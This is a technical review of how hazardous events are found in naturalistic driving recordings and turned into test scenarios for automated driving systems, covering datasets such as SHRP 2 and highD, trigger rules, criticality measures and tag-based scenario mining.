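# Finding hazardous events in traffic data and turning them into test scenarios for automated driving

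## What scenario elicitation is and which driving data it uses

Scenario elicitation is the step in testing automated vehicles that determines which traffic situations the tests must include. An automated vehicle runs on an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task under stated conditions without a human driving. Those conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather and traffic, make up the system's operational design domain (ODD). Engineers can list the situations from expert knowledge or extract them from naturalistic driving data, which are recordings of people driving normally, made from instrumented cars, drones or roadside sensors. From recordings, engineers can also measure how often each situation occurs and how the people in it move.

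The older way to show that a vehicle is safe is to drive it a long way and count what goes wrong. Kalra and Paddock (2016) found in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that automated vehicles would have to drive millions of miles, and possibly billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of injuries and deaths. Manufacturers validate driver-assistance systems by distance driven, but Steimle, Menzel and Maurer (2021) write in *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* that this would take too much time and money for automated vehicles. They borrow the term "approval trap" for this problem.

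Developers therefore pick situations, run the system through them in simulation, on a test track or on the road, and use the results to argue that the system is safe in traffic generally. This reduces the mileage needed, but developers then have to show that the chosen situations are the ones that matter. Careful testing later cannot make up for a situation that was left out.

### Scenarios at three levels of detail

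The usual definition of a scenario in this field comes from Ulbrich and colleagues, as quoted by Steimle and colleagues. A scenario describes how several scenes develop from one to the next over time, starting with an initial scene. Each scene is a snapshot of the road, the road users and the relations between them. A test case is a scenario plus pass/fail criteria, such as that the vehicle under test must not touch any other road user.

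How precisely a scenario should be described depends on its use. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, examined the development process in ISO 26262, the standard on faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, and found that its phases have contradictory requirements for scenarios. Experts who look for hazards early in the process need descriptions in words, which they can discuss and extend, while a test bench needs exact numbers in a machine-readable file. Menzel and colleagues therefore proposed three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words from an agreed vocabulary. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, each with a range of values, and may add probability distributions and conditions that link one parameter to another. A concrete scenario gives every parameter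 a single value.

The ego vehicle is the vehicle whose point of view the scenario follows, and the tested system later replaces it. In the functional scenario for a cut-in, for example, the ego vehicle drives in the left lane of a straight two-lane motorway, and a slower car in the right lane moves over in front of it. The table shows the other two levels, with figures that are only illustrative.

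| Parameter | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ego vehicle | 100 to 140 km/h | 130 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | 70 to 120 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Gap when the other car crosses the lane marking | 5 to 80 m | 25 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 2 to 8 s | 4 s |
| Condition | other car slower than ego vehicle | holds |

In the concrete scenario, the ego vehicle is closing on a car 25 metres ahead at about 8.3 metres per second, so it would hit the car in three seconds if neither changed speed. With a gap of 60 metres, it would take more than seven seconds. One logical scenario therefore contains both hazardous and routine cases, and the description "cut-in on a motorway" does not distinguish between them.

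*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) defines the logical level mathematically. A logical scenario *L* has a list of parameters (α₁, …, αₙ) and a list of value ranges (V₁, …, Vₙ), where each range is a set of real numbers. The state space of *L* is the product V₁ × … × Vₙ, the set of all combinations of values, and a concrete scenario is one point in it. The cut-in has four parameters, and its state space is the box [100, 140] × [70, 120] × [5, 80] × [2, 8]. The concrete scenario above is the point (130, 100, 25, 4). The condition that the other car is slower excludes part of the box, including the point (100, 120, 25, 4), which lies within all four ranges but describes a car that pulls away. If there is a probability distribution over the box, it gives the share of real cut-ins in each part.

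The parameter ranges contain infinitely many combinations, so testers run a finite selection. Ten values for each of four parameters already make 10,000 combinations, and Neurohr and colleagues note that any such grid leaves gaps where a safety violation can go undiscovered.

The 2018 definitions leave open whether a concrete scenario fixes only the starting conditions or the whole course of events. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) aims to remove this ambiguity by naming each reading. A trajectory-level concrete scenario assigns a scene to every point in time, which is what a recording provides. An attribute-level concrete scenario fixes a starting scene and leaves the rest to models of how each road user moves. The difference matters when an ADS replaces the recorded driver. If the ADS brakes earlier or later than that driver did, the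 recorded movements of anyone who was reacting to the driver no longer fit.

On this account, a logical scenario maps a parameter space to concrete scenarios. Once the models are fixed, each point in the space produces one course of events. Two laboratories can therefore use identical parameter ranges and still run different tests if they model the other driver differently. The 2025 paper also describes a gap between theory and practice. OpenSCENARIO, the standard file format for describing road users' movements to a simulator, has supported parameter ranges since version 1.1 of its XML form. It did not adopt relations between parameters, such as "slower than", because practitioners had not taken them up.

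### Experts, data and the chain from recording to test

In the 2020 framework of Neurohr and colleagues, elicitation comes first. Engineers derive scenario classes, usually as logical scenarios, and set safety requirements for each class. They then derive test cases, run them, evaluate the results and build a safety argument from them. ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022) gives guidance on this type of process for limited-access highways.

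Expert-driven elicitation starts from traffic law, regulations, system specifications and existing scenario catalogues. Some groups first write this knowledge into an ontology, a formal list of the things that can occur on a road and the relations between them, and then run a safety analysis on it. The weakness of this approach is that experts list only the phenomena they think of. Systematic methods can help them miss fewer of the phenomena that matter on the road but cannot guarantee completeness, and there are too many combinations of road, weather and behaviour for people to go through by hand.

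Data-driven elicitation instead assumes that the relevant phenomena leave traces in recorded data. Neurohr and colleagues attach two conditions. First, the phenomenon has to be present in the data model, or somebody has to spot it while going through the recorded scenarios. Second, someone has to argue that the recording locations represent the ODD, that the sensors were accurate enough, and that the choice of what to record was sensible. The approach therefore still depends on expert judgement, but in the choice of data. Many groups combine expert-based and data-driven elicitation, with experts defining the classes and recordings supplying the probabilities.

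For recordings, the same paper outlines four steps. Researchers first observe traffic on a large scale, then detect hazardous events in the recordings, for instance with a neural network. Next, they convert those events into logical scenarios, for instance with the challenger framework, which describes a scenario through the road user or object that the ego vehicle would hit if it did not react. Finally, they attach probability distributions from the observed data. A hazardous event here is a recorded crash, near-crash or serious conflict between road users. A near-crash is an event in which only a rapid evasive manoeuvre prevented a crash.

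Information about the cut-in can be lost during detection or conversion. Suppose a recorded driver brakes hard for a car that pulls in 25 metres ahead. If the detector misses the event, it never becomes a scenario. If the detector finds it, the conversion keeps only the four numbers in the table, so the probabilities leave out everything else, including the low sun that may have delayed the driver's reaction.

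A variant of the chain skips the search for danger. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (de Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues, 2024) describes the nine steps of StreetWise, a method from the Dutch research organisation TNO. Engineers collect data, tag simple activities such as a lane change or braking, mine scenarios from combinations of tags and road layout, compute parameters for each scenario, and derive statistics. They use the statistics to generate test scenarios, then run the tests, evaluate the system and monitor it on the road, where new data can reveal situations they had overlooked. The database keeps harmless cut-ins as well as dangerous ones. This makes it much larger, but engineers need the ordinary cut-ins to work out how rare a dangerous one is.

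De Gelder and colleagues also stress that a test scenario is not a copy of what happened. Testers may sample or interpolate values that no one observed, and they simplify. A consumer test of emergency braking usually involves one vehicle and one collision partner, while the real situation it is based on may have involved several road users and a different road.

Scenario elicitation can also start from incidents involving the ADS itself. *Workflows for safety engineers*, from ASAM, the standards body behind OpenSCENARIO, begins with a logged incident. The engineer runs a sensitivity analysis to find which parameters matter, and adds a new logical scenario only if the existing pool cannot reproduce the incident in all its imagined variants.

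### Four kinds of recording

*The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) compares instrumented private cars, test vehicles, roadside sensors and drones as sources of driving data. The criteria are whether people behave naturally under observation, how completely the recording describes the road and the movements on it, how much effort recording takes, and how freely one can choose the place, time and weather. Drones do well in the comparison, which Krajewski and colleagues published with their own drone dataset, though they openly acknowledge the limits of drones.

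The table below lists sizes for examples of each kind. The SHRP 2 figures come from *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (Ali, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024), and the figures for the vehicle logs and SinD 2.0 come from *SinD 2.0* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The inD figures come from *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026), and the figures for the accident recordings come from *Enhancing Highway Safety* (Zimmer, Greer and colleagues, 2025).

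| Dataset | Recorded from | Place | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHRP 2 | private cars | six locations in the US | 34.5 million miles, over 3,500 drivers |
| highD | drone | six motorway sites near Cologne | 16.5 hours, 110,000 vehicles |
| inD | drone | four intersections in Aachen | about 10 hours, 13,599 road users |
| SinD 2.0 | drone | six intersections in four Chinese cities | 22.8 hours, about 53,000 road users |
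| Waymo Open Motion | test fleet | US cities | 574 hours, 7.6 million tracks |
| Argoverse 2 | test fleet | US cities | 763 hours, 13.9 million tracks |
| nuPlan | test fleet | US and Singapore | 1,282 hours, about 5 million tracks |
| TUMTraf-A | roadside sensors | A9 motorway, Germany | 48,144 frames at 10 per second |

Hours are hard to compare across the rows. An hour of drone video records every vehicle on the stretch of road below, so highD's 16.5 hours add up to 45,000 kilometres of driving. An hour from a test vehicle records only that vehicle and whatever its sensors detected around it.

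**Instrumented private cars.** The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute ran the 100-Car study in the early 2000s. It also houses the data from a far larger successor, the naturalistic driving study of the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2). Between 2010 and 2013, volunteers drove cars with cameras, radar, GPS and motion sensors that recorded every trip from start to finish. Ali and colleagues count about 2,000 crashes and 7,000 near-crashes, which an algorithm flagged and people then checked on video. That is roughly one crash or near-crash every 3,800 miles and one crash every 17,000 miles. The crashes range from minor to severe, but none was fatal. For deaths, Ali and colleagues use US police records, which cover about 32,000 fatal crashes a year but lack the time series of speeds and positions needed to extract trajectories.

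No other kind of recording combines so many miles with video of the driver, but these recordings capture the car's surroundings less well. Krajewski and colleagues assume that production sensors cover only the road ahead, so their data describe a scenario only in part. The drivers also know they are being recorded, and volunteers may not be typical drivers. Europe's euroFOT project, which ended in 2012, is similar in scale, with more than 35 million kilometres from about 1,200 drivers. Neither collection is freely available to the public.

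Data from customers' cars could extend the method to whole fleets. In *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, argue that only data from end users' vehicles can be representative enough for the statistics that safety standards require. They assume without testing that stationary observation is insufficient, and they acknowledge that storage, bandwidth and privacy limit the data a production car can send back.

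**Drones.** Drivers do not notice a drone at a height of about 100 metres, and from above no vehicle hides another. Each pixel in the highD videos covers about 10 centimetres of road. But each recording covers only some 420 metres of motorway, and a vehicle stays in view for a median of 13.6 seconds. The team flew only in sunny, windless weather between 8 am and 5 pm, so the data cannot support an ODD that includes rain or darkness. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) extracted test scenarios from highD for the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which then applied up to 60 km/h, and found that most traffic in highD is faster than that.

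Serious events are also rare. At SHRP 2's rate of one crash or near-crash every 3,800 miles, highD's 45,000 kilometres would contain about seven. This is a rough estimate, since SHRP 2 covers all types of road, but it shows why a drone dataset with many lane changes may contain few near-crashes.

Later datasets cover busier places. inD records intersections without traffic lights, and exiD (2022) records stretches of German motorway where vehicles interact heavily. Releases from the past fifteen months tend to cover mixed and congested traffic. *FLUID* (2025) covers conflicts at signalised intersections, and both *HetroD* (2026) and *VRUD* (2026) cover motor vehicles among pedestrians and riders. *The Swarm Intelligence Freeway-Urban Trajectories (SWIFTraj) Dataset* (2026) argues that drone data contain a richer set of scenarios than vehicle logs, especially in congestion. *Benchmarking Autonomous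 Vehicles* (Zhang, Wang and Shum, 2026) describes what may be the largest collection, with more than 7.5 million trajectories by January 2026.

Li and colleagues released SinD 2.0 in July 2026 with traffic-light states and labels for violations and blocked views. They report 32,682 safety-critical events, more than 1,400 an hour. They count an event when the time to collision, or the time between one road user leaving a shared patch of road and another entering it, falls below three seconds. This happens routinely at crowded intersections without alarming anyone, so these events are not near-crashes in the SHRP 2 sense and the two counts are not comparable.

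**Test-fleet logs.** Vehicles that companies use to develop automated driving carry cameras, laser scanners and radar that cover all directions, so their logs record one vehicle's surroundings better than any private car can. The logs also keep images that can show glare or an odd object. But the sensors have limited range, their accuracy falls with distance, and parked vans and trucks block their view. Because the sensors are conspicuous, they may also change how nearby drivers behave, a concern raised in *The ConScenD Dataset* and by Krajewski and colleagues. Researchers who reuse these logs often discard the images. For example, *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (2026) extracted interactions from the Waymo, nuPlan and Lyft logs and two drone datasets using only trajectories.

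Roadside cameras and laser scanners on masts can watch one place for any length of time, in most weather, so they may record a real crash. The TUMTraf datasets from the Munich area cover both motorway and intersection traffic. As part of TUMTraf, Zimmer and colleagues published recordings of real accidents on the A9 motorway, including overturned and burning vehicles, from four cameras and laser scanners. The 48,144 frames amount to at most about 80 minutes of footage. Roadside sensors cover only a fixed location, a vehicle close to the mast can hide others, and drivers who mistake the equipment for a speed camera may slow down. Occlusion is frequent enough in one of the Munich intersection datasets that *OCTR2A* (2026) took its trajectories from the laser-scanner annotations instead of the camera images. *UrbanIng-V2X* (2025) addresses occlusion by combining sensors on several vehicles with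 roadside sensors at three intersections.

### Hazardous for the driver or for the system

All four kinds of recording mostly show people driving, so the hazardous events in them were hazardous for people. The safety standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), uses "hazardous" differently. It deals with vehicles that behave dangerously although nothing in them is broken, for example because the software misperceives the environment or copes badly with variations in its sensor input. A triggering condition is something in the scenario, such as glare or an odd object, that sets off this behaviour. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Reichenbächer and colleagues summarise the hazardous ones as those that cause hazardous behaviour, so whether a scenario is hazardous in this sense depends on the system driving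 through it.

Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour", although the definitions of hazard and triggering condition both depend on it. They propose "behaviour of the functionality which can lead to a hazard", where a hazard is any potential source of harm. In ISO 21448, "hazardous event" can mean either a moment in time or a combination of a hazard with a situation. Neither matches its meaning in the data-mining literature, which is a recorded crash or near-crash.

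Putze and colleagues describe a scenario that is hazardous for an ADS but does not look hazardous in a recording of a human driver. An ADS follows a truck carrying plates of ice. Its sensors can detect the load of a vehicle ahead only to a limited extent, so it fails to increase its distance, which is the hazardous behaviour. A human driver who notices the ice drops back. The recording then shows a car behind a truck with a generous gap, and a search for hard braking or short distances would miss it. Conversely, a driver looking at a phone may brake late for a queue and nearly crash, where an ADS that had detected the queue in time would have stopped.

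*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, splits a critical scenario into triggering conditions and safety-critical situations, either of which may be unknown. Recordings of human driving mainly provide the situations. A near-crash mined from them is a hazardous scenario in the ISO sense only if the ADS under test behaves hazardously in it, which has to be tested.

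## Flagging hazardous events with rules and criticality measures

The simplest way to find hazardous events in recordings is to set numerical criteria for danger and search for events that meet them. Some rules use only the recorded car's motion, for example braking harder than a set limit. Others use a criticality measure, a number computed from the positions and speeds of two road users that expresses how close they are to colliding. Researchers can also search for a type of manoeuvre, dangerous or not, and measure the danger afterwards.

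### The trigger search in SHRP 2

In *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, Hankey, Perez and McClafferty (2016) report that the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute searched 5,512,900 trip files with a dozen motion rules, called triggers. Trained reviewers then watched the video around the flagged moments and confirmed 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes.

The reviewers' written definition of a crash covers any contact that measurably transfers kinetic energy and any unplanned departure from the road, so most of the crashes were slight. Of the 1,541 that Hankey and colleagues list by severity, 637 are tyre strikes with little risk, such as clipping a kerb in a tight turn, and only 271 were probably serious enough to report to the police. Near-crashes exclude manoeuvres that the driver had planned. Reviewers called an event a crash-relevant conflict, and did not analyse it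 further, if the evasion was less urgent than in a near-crash but more urgent than a normal manoeuvre.

The table lists the triggers for which Hankey and colleagues report results by event type. One g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s², and the yaw rate is how fast the car's heading changes.

| Trigger | Fires when | Crashes | Near-crashes | Valid hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | deceleration reaches 0.65 g | 626 | 3,950 | 22% |
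| Freeway braking | deceleration reaches 0.3 g on a freeway | 28 | 1,500 | 8% |
| Anti-lock brakes | the system activates | 456 | 1,462 | 4% |
| Yaw rate | the car swings from 8°/s one way to 8°/s the other within 0.75 s, at 30 mph or more | 25 | 61 | 3% |
| Lateral acceleration | it stays at 0.75 g or more for 0.2 s | 218 | 71 | 2% |
| Forward acceleration | it reaches 0.5 g | 241 | 41 | 2% |
| Evasive steering | lateral acceleration changes by more than 1 g per second for 0.8 s | 384 | 56 | 1% |
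| Traction control | the system activates | 96 | 22 | 1% |
| Stability control | the system activates | 17 | 6 | 1% |
| Swerve | the change in yaw rate completes a full wave beyond ±15°/s² within 2 s | 32 | 17 | under 1% |
| Airbag | the airbag signal appears | 1 | 0 | under 1% |

The last column is close to precision, the share of flagged events that are real, but it counts crash-relevant conflicts as valid, and these make up half of the valid hits for hard braking. From the counts, reviewers must have checked about 42,000 hard-braking hits, of which about 11% were crashes or near-crashes. The triggers for forward acceleration and evasive steering flagged several times more crashes than near-crashes, probably because hitting a kerb jolts the car in a way that an avoided collision does not. Only one of the more than a hundred airbag hits was a crash. One event can set off several triggers,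 so the rows do not add up to a total.

Drivers could also press a button to report an incident, and 15% of the presses led to a valid event. Some of these events happened in front of the car without involving it. Reviewers found a few more events through damage reports and while watching video for other purposes.

### Why the number of near-crashes grew

Data collection for SHRP 2 ended in 2013, but the number of identified crashes and near-crashes kept rising. The Transportation Research Board's *Release of Enhanced SHRP 2 Naturalistic Driving Study Safety Data Website* (2015) reported a combined total of just over 3,000 in January 2015, and the 2016 total was 4,254. *Harnessing Ambient Sensing & Naturalistic Driving Systems* (2020) analysed 1,877 crashes and 6,881 near-crashes, and *Second strategic highway research program naturalistic driving study methods* gives more than 1,900 and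 more than 6,900. Since 2016, the number of identified crashes has risen by about a quarter, while the number of near-crashes has grown to two and a half times its earlier level.

Data collection had ended, so the extra events must have come from further searching or from reviewers reclassifying old hits. Hankey and colleagues had expected such growth. Their project gave priority to crashes, and reviewers started with the strongest signals. By the end of the project, they had reviewed parts of only about 6.7% of the trip files. The hard-braking trigger alone had 3,950 valid near-crash hits, more than the 2,705 near-crashes in the database. Hankey and colleagues do not explain the difference. Either the trigger fired repeatedly in some events, or reviewers had confirmed near-crashes that nobody had yet annotated. Such a backlog would account for part of the later growth.

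The 2016 list therefore held about 39% of the near-crashes known a few years later. Over 34.5 million miles, its 2,705 near-crashes work out to one every 12,800 miles, while the later 6,900 work out to one every 5,000. A developer who used the 2016 list would have underestimated exposure by a factor of 2.5.

Hankey and colleagues expected most of the undetected crashes to be slight, because a severe crash leaves a strong signal and reviewers would have reached it early. They were less confident about near-crashes, where signal strength is a weaker guide to severity. In their example, a car almost hits the participant's car from the side. If neither driver brakes or steers hard, no trigger fires, and the event is lost unless the participant presses the button. The definition of a near-crash includes evasion by a pedestrian or another driver, but the triggers measured only the participant's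 own car. If a cyclist jumps clear and the car drives on, the car's accelerometer records ordinary driving. Hankey and colleagues recommended adding triggers that use the forward radar.

### Four measures of criticality

A criticality measure takes the other road user into account. When the ego vehicle follows another vehicle, let *v* be the ego vehicle's speed, *u* the speed of the vehicle ahead, and *d* the bumper-to-bumper gap. When two paths cross, let *t*₁ be the time the first road user leaves the shared patch of road and *t*₂ the time the second one enters it.

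- Time to collision (TTC) = *d* / (*v* − *u*), if *v* is greater than *u*
- Time headway = *d* / *v*
- Required deceleration = (*v* − *u*)² / (2*d*)
- Post-encroachment time (PET) = *t*₂ − *t*₁

TTC assumes that both vehicles keep their speed and course. It has no finite value if the ego vehicle is not closing in. Headway is the time the ego vehicle needs to cover the gap, whatever the other vehicle does next. Traffic engineers often measure headway from front bumper to front bumper, which adds the length of the vehicle ahead. Required deceleration is the lowest constant deceleration that avoids contact. If the ego vehicle brakes at a rate *a*, it gains (*v* − *u*)² / (2*a*) on the vehicle ahead before their speeds match. Setting this distance equal to *d* and solving for *a* gives the formula.

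Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s when a car at 25 m/s cuts in 20 metres ahead. The TTC is 20 / 5 = 4 seconds, the headway is 20 / 30 = 0.67 seconds, and the required deceleration is 5² / (2 × 20), or about 0.63 m/s².

A search by headway would flag this cut-in as critical, but a search by TTC or braking would discard it. McClafferty and Walker (2024), in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*, trace the common TTC limit of 1.5 seconds to work on traffic conflicts from the 1980s and 1990s. The cut-in's TTC of 4 seconds is well above that limit, and also above the looser limit of 3 seconds used for the SinD 2.0 drone data. The required deceleration is a tenth of SHRP 2's hard-braking threshold, so the driver could probably ease off the accelerator without braking. But the headway is only a third of the 2 seconds that driving instructors recommend.

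The measures disagree because TTC and required deceleration describe what happens if the other car continues at 25 m/s, while headway is a better guide to what happens if it slows down. Suppose the other car brakes at 6 m/s² and the ego driver does the same one second later. The other car stops after 52 metres. The ego vehicle travels 30 metres before its brakes come on and needs another 75 to stop, 105 in total. It has only 72 metres available, the 20-metre gap plus the other car's 52, so it hits the other car.

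A routine stop can also produce a low time to collision (TTC). Suppose a driver at 10 m/s starts to brake 22 metres behind a stationary queue, slows at a gentle 2.5 m/s² and stops two metres short. TTC and headway are both 2.2 seconds when braking starts. As the speed and the gap shrink, TTC falls to a minimum of about 1.26 seconds at 3.2 m/s. A search for any moment with a TTC below 1.5 seconds would flag this stop as a conflict. An older definition from Hydén's 1987 work, cited by McClafferty and Walker, avoids this because it uses the TTC at the moment evasive action starts.

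Required deceleration also changes with time. If the ego driver in the cut-in does nothing, the required deceleration rises from 0.63 m/s² to 2.5 m/s² after three seconds. After about 3.7 seconds it reaches 8 m/s², a value researchers use for emergency braking. An ISO classification that McClafferty and Walker describe compares the braking a situation requires with the most the vehicle can achieve. Once the required braking exceeds that maximum, braking can no longer prevent the crash.

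Post-encroachment time (PET) suits intersections, where a turning car and a cyclist may never follow each other. If the car clears the crossing at 10.0 seconds and the cyclist enters it at 11.2, the PET is 1.2 seconds. Both times are observed, so PET requires no prediction, but for the same reason it misses some emergencies. If a cyclist brakes hard, stops at the kerb and enters the crossing five seconds after the car clears it, the PET is five seconds, which looks harmless.

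None of these four measures accounts for the harm a collision would cause. McClafferty and Walker quote an objection by Zheng and colleagues that a conflict between a truck and a pedestrian can have the same TTC as one between a bicycle and a pedestrian, yet the two should not have the same severity. Extended Delta-V is one way to address this. It estimates the change in each party's velocity in the crash from their masses, speeds and angle of approach. It also uses an assumed braking rate, since overhead video does not show how hard a driver could still brake.

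### Choosing a threshold

No measure has a natural boundary between safe and dangerous, so researchers set the threshold by weighing false alarms against missed events. In SHRP 2, each false alarm took up a reviewer's time. On freeways, the team lowered the braking threshold from 0.65 g to 0.3 g and found 1,500 near-crash hits, but the share of valid hits dropped to 8%. Hankey and colleagues say that project resources influenced the thresholds.

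Precision is easy to measure because someone can watch the flagged clips. Recall, the share of real events that the search flags, is much harder to measure because someone must also look through driving that no rule has flagged, where near-crashes are very rare. SHRP 2 reviewers annotated 32,586 randomly selected clips of ordinary driving as a comparison group. The clips are about 20 seconds long and total about 180 hours. At an average of 30 mph, they would cover some 5,400 miles, in which one would expect a single near-crash. Estimating recall would require a sample many times larger.

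A better rule can reduce the reviewers' work without changing the threshold. *Using Functional Classification to Enhance Naturalistic Driving Data Crash/Near Crash Algorithms* reports a classifier that uses the pattern of the yaw rate over time. The classifier removed 42% of the invalid yaw-rate triggers and kept 92% of the crashes and 81% of the near-crashes. Losing 19% of the near-crashes may be acceptable in a study of crash causes, but it is harder to accept when the aim is a complete list of scenarios, because the lost events may be of an unusual kind.

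The threshold and the reviewers' judgement can change the result by orders of magnitude. *A Method for Vehicle Collision Risk Assessment* (2020) also flagged unusual vehicle motion and used video to discard events that were not safety-critical. It found 3,374 near-crashes and one crash in 30 days of driving, whereas SHRP 2 has fewer than four near-crashes per crash. Part of the difference comes from SHRP 2's broad definition of a crash, which includes kerb strikes. But the two studies clearly also use "near-crash" to mean different things, so their counts cannot be pooled to estimate how often a scenario occurs.

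Some researchers propose a separate threshold for each driver, since some people habitually brake later or follow more closely. *Near-Crash Identification in a Connected Vehicle Environment* compares fixed and driver-specific thresholds on two sets of trajectories from NGSIM, an American collection of recorded traffic, and finds the driver-specific ones more realistic. But they could miss hazards that test scenarios should cover. If a driver always follows at half a second, a threshold adapted to that driver would not flag this behaviour, although an automated vehicle in front of or beside that driver still has to deal with it. Other researchers train models to estimate risk from the data instead of setting thresholds by hand.

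### How measurement errors become hazardous events

Each measure reacts differently to sensor noise. Suppose the recording gives a closing speed of 4 or 6 m/s in the cut-in instead of 5. TTC is then 5 or 3.3 seconds, and required deceleration, which depends on the square of the closing speed, is 0.4 or 0.9 m/s². A 1 m/s error in the ego vehicle's speed changes the headway by only about 0.02 seconds.

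The errors are worse when the speeds are computed from positions. If one position in a trajectory sampled ten times a second is off by 10 centimetres, the width of one pixel in the highD videos, the speed computed from that position and the previous one is wrong by 1 m/s. The next speed is wrong by 1 m/s in the opposite direction. The acceleration computed from these two speeds is then wrong by 20 m/s², three times SHRP 2's hard-braking threshold. A search for extreme values will pick out such errors ahead of real events.

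Researchers therefore smooth the data first, but smoothing can remove real events, because an emergency stop is also an abrupt change in speed. The stronger the smoothing, the more it flattens the peak deceleration that the search needs. For their yaw-rate trigger, Hankey and colleagues instead left the signal unsmoothed and discarded any flagged event whose neighbouring samples were inconsistent with one another.

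### Mining by tags

Searching by manoeuvre makes the choice of a danger threshold less urgent. *Real-World Scenario Mining for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Manders and colleagues, 2020) describes the two steps that StreetWise later adopted, tagging and then searching for combinations of tags.

The tagging rules allow for noise. The software detects acceleration by comparing the current speed with the lowest speed of the past second, rather than by using the momentary acceleration. An acceleration starts when the speed is at least 0.1 m/s above that minimum, does not fall again in the following second, and goes on to rise by at least 1 m/s in total. The software detects a lane change by the ego vehicle when the distances to the left and right lane markings both jump by more than a metre, which happens because the left marking becomes the right one, or the reverse, as the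 car crosses it. It detects lane changes by other vehicles when they cross a line of the ego vehicle's lane. A vehicle is tagged "leader" if it is the nearest one ahead in the same lane and its time headway is below a limit. A digital map shows whether the road is a motorway.

In the second step, the software finds cut-ins by searching for two sets of tags, one immediately after the other. In the first set, the ego vehicle is keeping its lane on a motorway while another vehicle changes lane to the left or right. The second set is the same, except that the other vehicle is now the leader. To search for a different scenario, an engineer writes a new combination of tags, which needs new code only if it includes a new tag.

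De Gelder and colleagues tested the method on four hours of driving in one car with three radars and a camera. The drivers followed a set route, mostly on motorways. The software found 33 of the 36 cut-ins and reported three that had not happened, so precision and recall were both 92%. It also found 18 of 19 cases of overtaking before a lane change, with no false detections. Because there were so few events, a 95% confidence interval for the recall on cut-ins is wide, from about 78% to 98%.

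The errors came from the sensors. In one missed cut-in, a third vehicle hid the one cutting in, and in three others the vehicle came out of a blind spot beside the ego vehicle. Missing the blind-spot cases is a systematic loss, because tests should include cut-ins where a car emerges from the blind spot and moves in close ahead. The three false reports came from inaccurate distances to the lane markings.

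Guo, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario Extraction from a Large Real-World Dataset*, extended the method to city traffic in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which consists of 9.1-second sequences. They first fill gaps in the trajectories by interpolation and smooth the speeds, assuming that any unsmooth speed is a measurement error. They then tag what each road user is doing, such as turning left, which requires a heading change of more than 45 degrees. Other tags describe the road user's relation to its surroundings, such as a pedestrian approaching a crosswalk.

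The tags for pairs of road users do relate to danger. Two road users are in "close proximity" if their bounding boxes would overlap when doubled in length and width. For "estimated collision", the software moves both boxes forward for five seconds at their current speed and turn rate and checks whether they touch. This amounts to a five-second TTC threshold that also works on curved paths.

Guo and colleagues then searched for left turns across the path of an oncoming vehicle, vehicles passing close to a cyclist, and pedestrians crossing a vehicle's lane on a collision course. In 30 simulated recordings, where they knew what had happened, the method found every case and made no false reports. In the Waymo data it extracted 215,090 scenarios, of which half were left turns, 38% pedestrian crossings and 12% cyclist passes. Guo and colleagues inspected 116 at random and found no errors, but a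 sample of that size is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 2.6%, or some 5,600 wrong scenarios.

They did not measure how many scenarios the method missed in the real data, since labelling a dataset of this size by hand is not feasible. The simulation cannot provide this number, because simulated trajectories lack the noise and gaps that caused the misses in the 2020 test. The 215,090 scenarios are also not all hazardous. A driver who waits for a gap and then turns left is briefly on a collision course with oncoming cars in the software's five-second forecast, even if everyone behaves well. To find the dangerous scenarios, an engineer still has to compute a criticality measure for each one and set a threshold.

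### Careless, harmless and evasive driving

Flagging an event does not reveal its cause. A driver may brake at 0.65 g because a child has run into the road, because they were looking at the radio when the queue ahead stopped, or because they like to brake late. Only the first case has a challenger, the child, that a test engineer could copy directly into a scenario. In the second, the queue was ordinary and the danger came from the driver's inattention. The third is better suited to a study of driving styles.

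The strength of a driver's reaction is not much help in judging severity, since drivers often brake harder than they have to. McClafferty and Walker therefore look at urgency and reaction separately. Their most severe level combines high urgency with a weak reaction, such as when a car turns left across the path of another at speed and the braking is only just enough. Next come high urgency with strong braking, then low urgency with strong braking. The least severe level covers events such as an animal in the road when the driver has plenty of time to slow down. A rule based on braking alone would rank low urgency with strong braking above the most severe level.

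McClafferty and Walker asked three experienced reviewers to give 76 near-crashes a "gut rating" on a four-level severity scale, and the ratings of some events differed by two or more levels. Agreement improved after they trained the raters and added written criteria based on TTC, relative speed and type of conflict. The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) then applied such ratings to 2,000 SHRP 2 near-crashes and found that the near-crashes informative about crash risk were those rated high or moderate in severity.

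Video of the driver can help distinguish carelessness from evasion. SHRP 2 reviewers coded 75 variables for each event, including what set it off, what the driver was doing in the seconds before, and who was at fault. But some of the variables needed to make this distinction were among the least reliable. Reviewers matched the expert coding 88% of the time overall, but only 70 to 80% of the time for the driver's behaviour and evasive manoeuvre. Reviewers who recoded an event months later often chose a different trigger. Drone recordings and most published fleet logs contain no video of the other drivers, so researchers can only guess from the trajectories whether a driver was careless or evading something.

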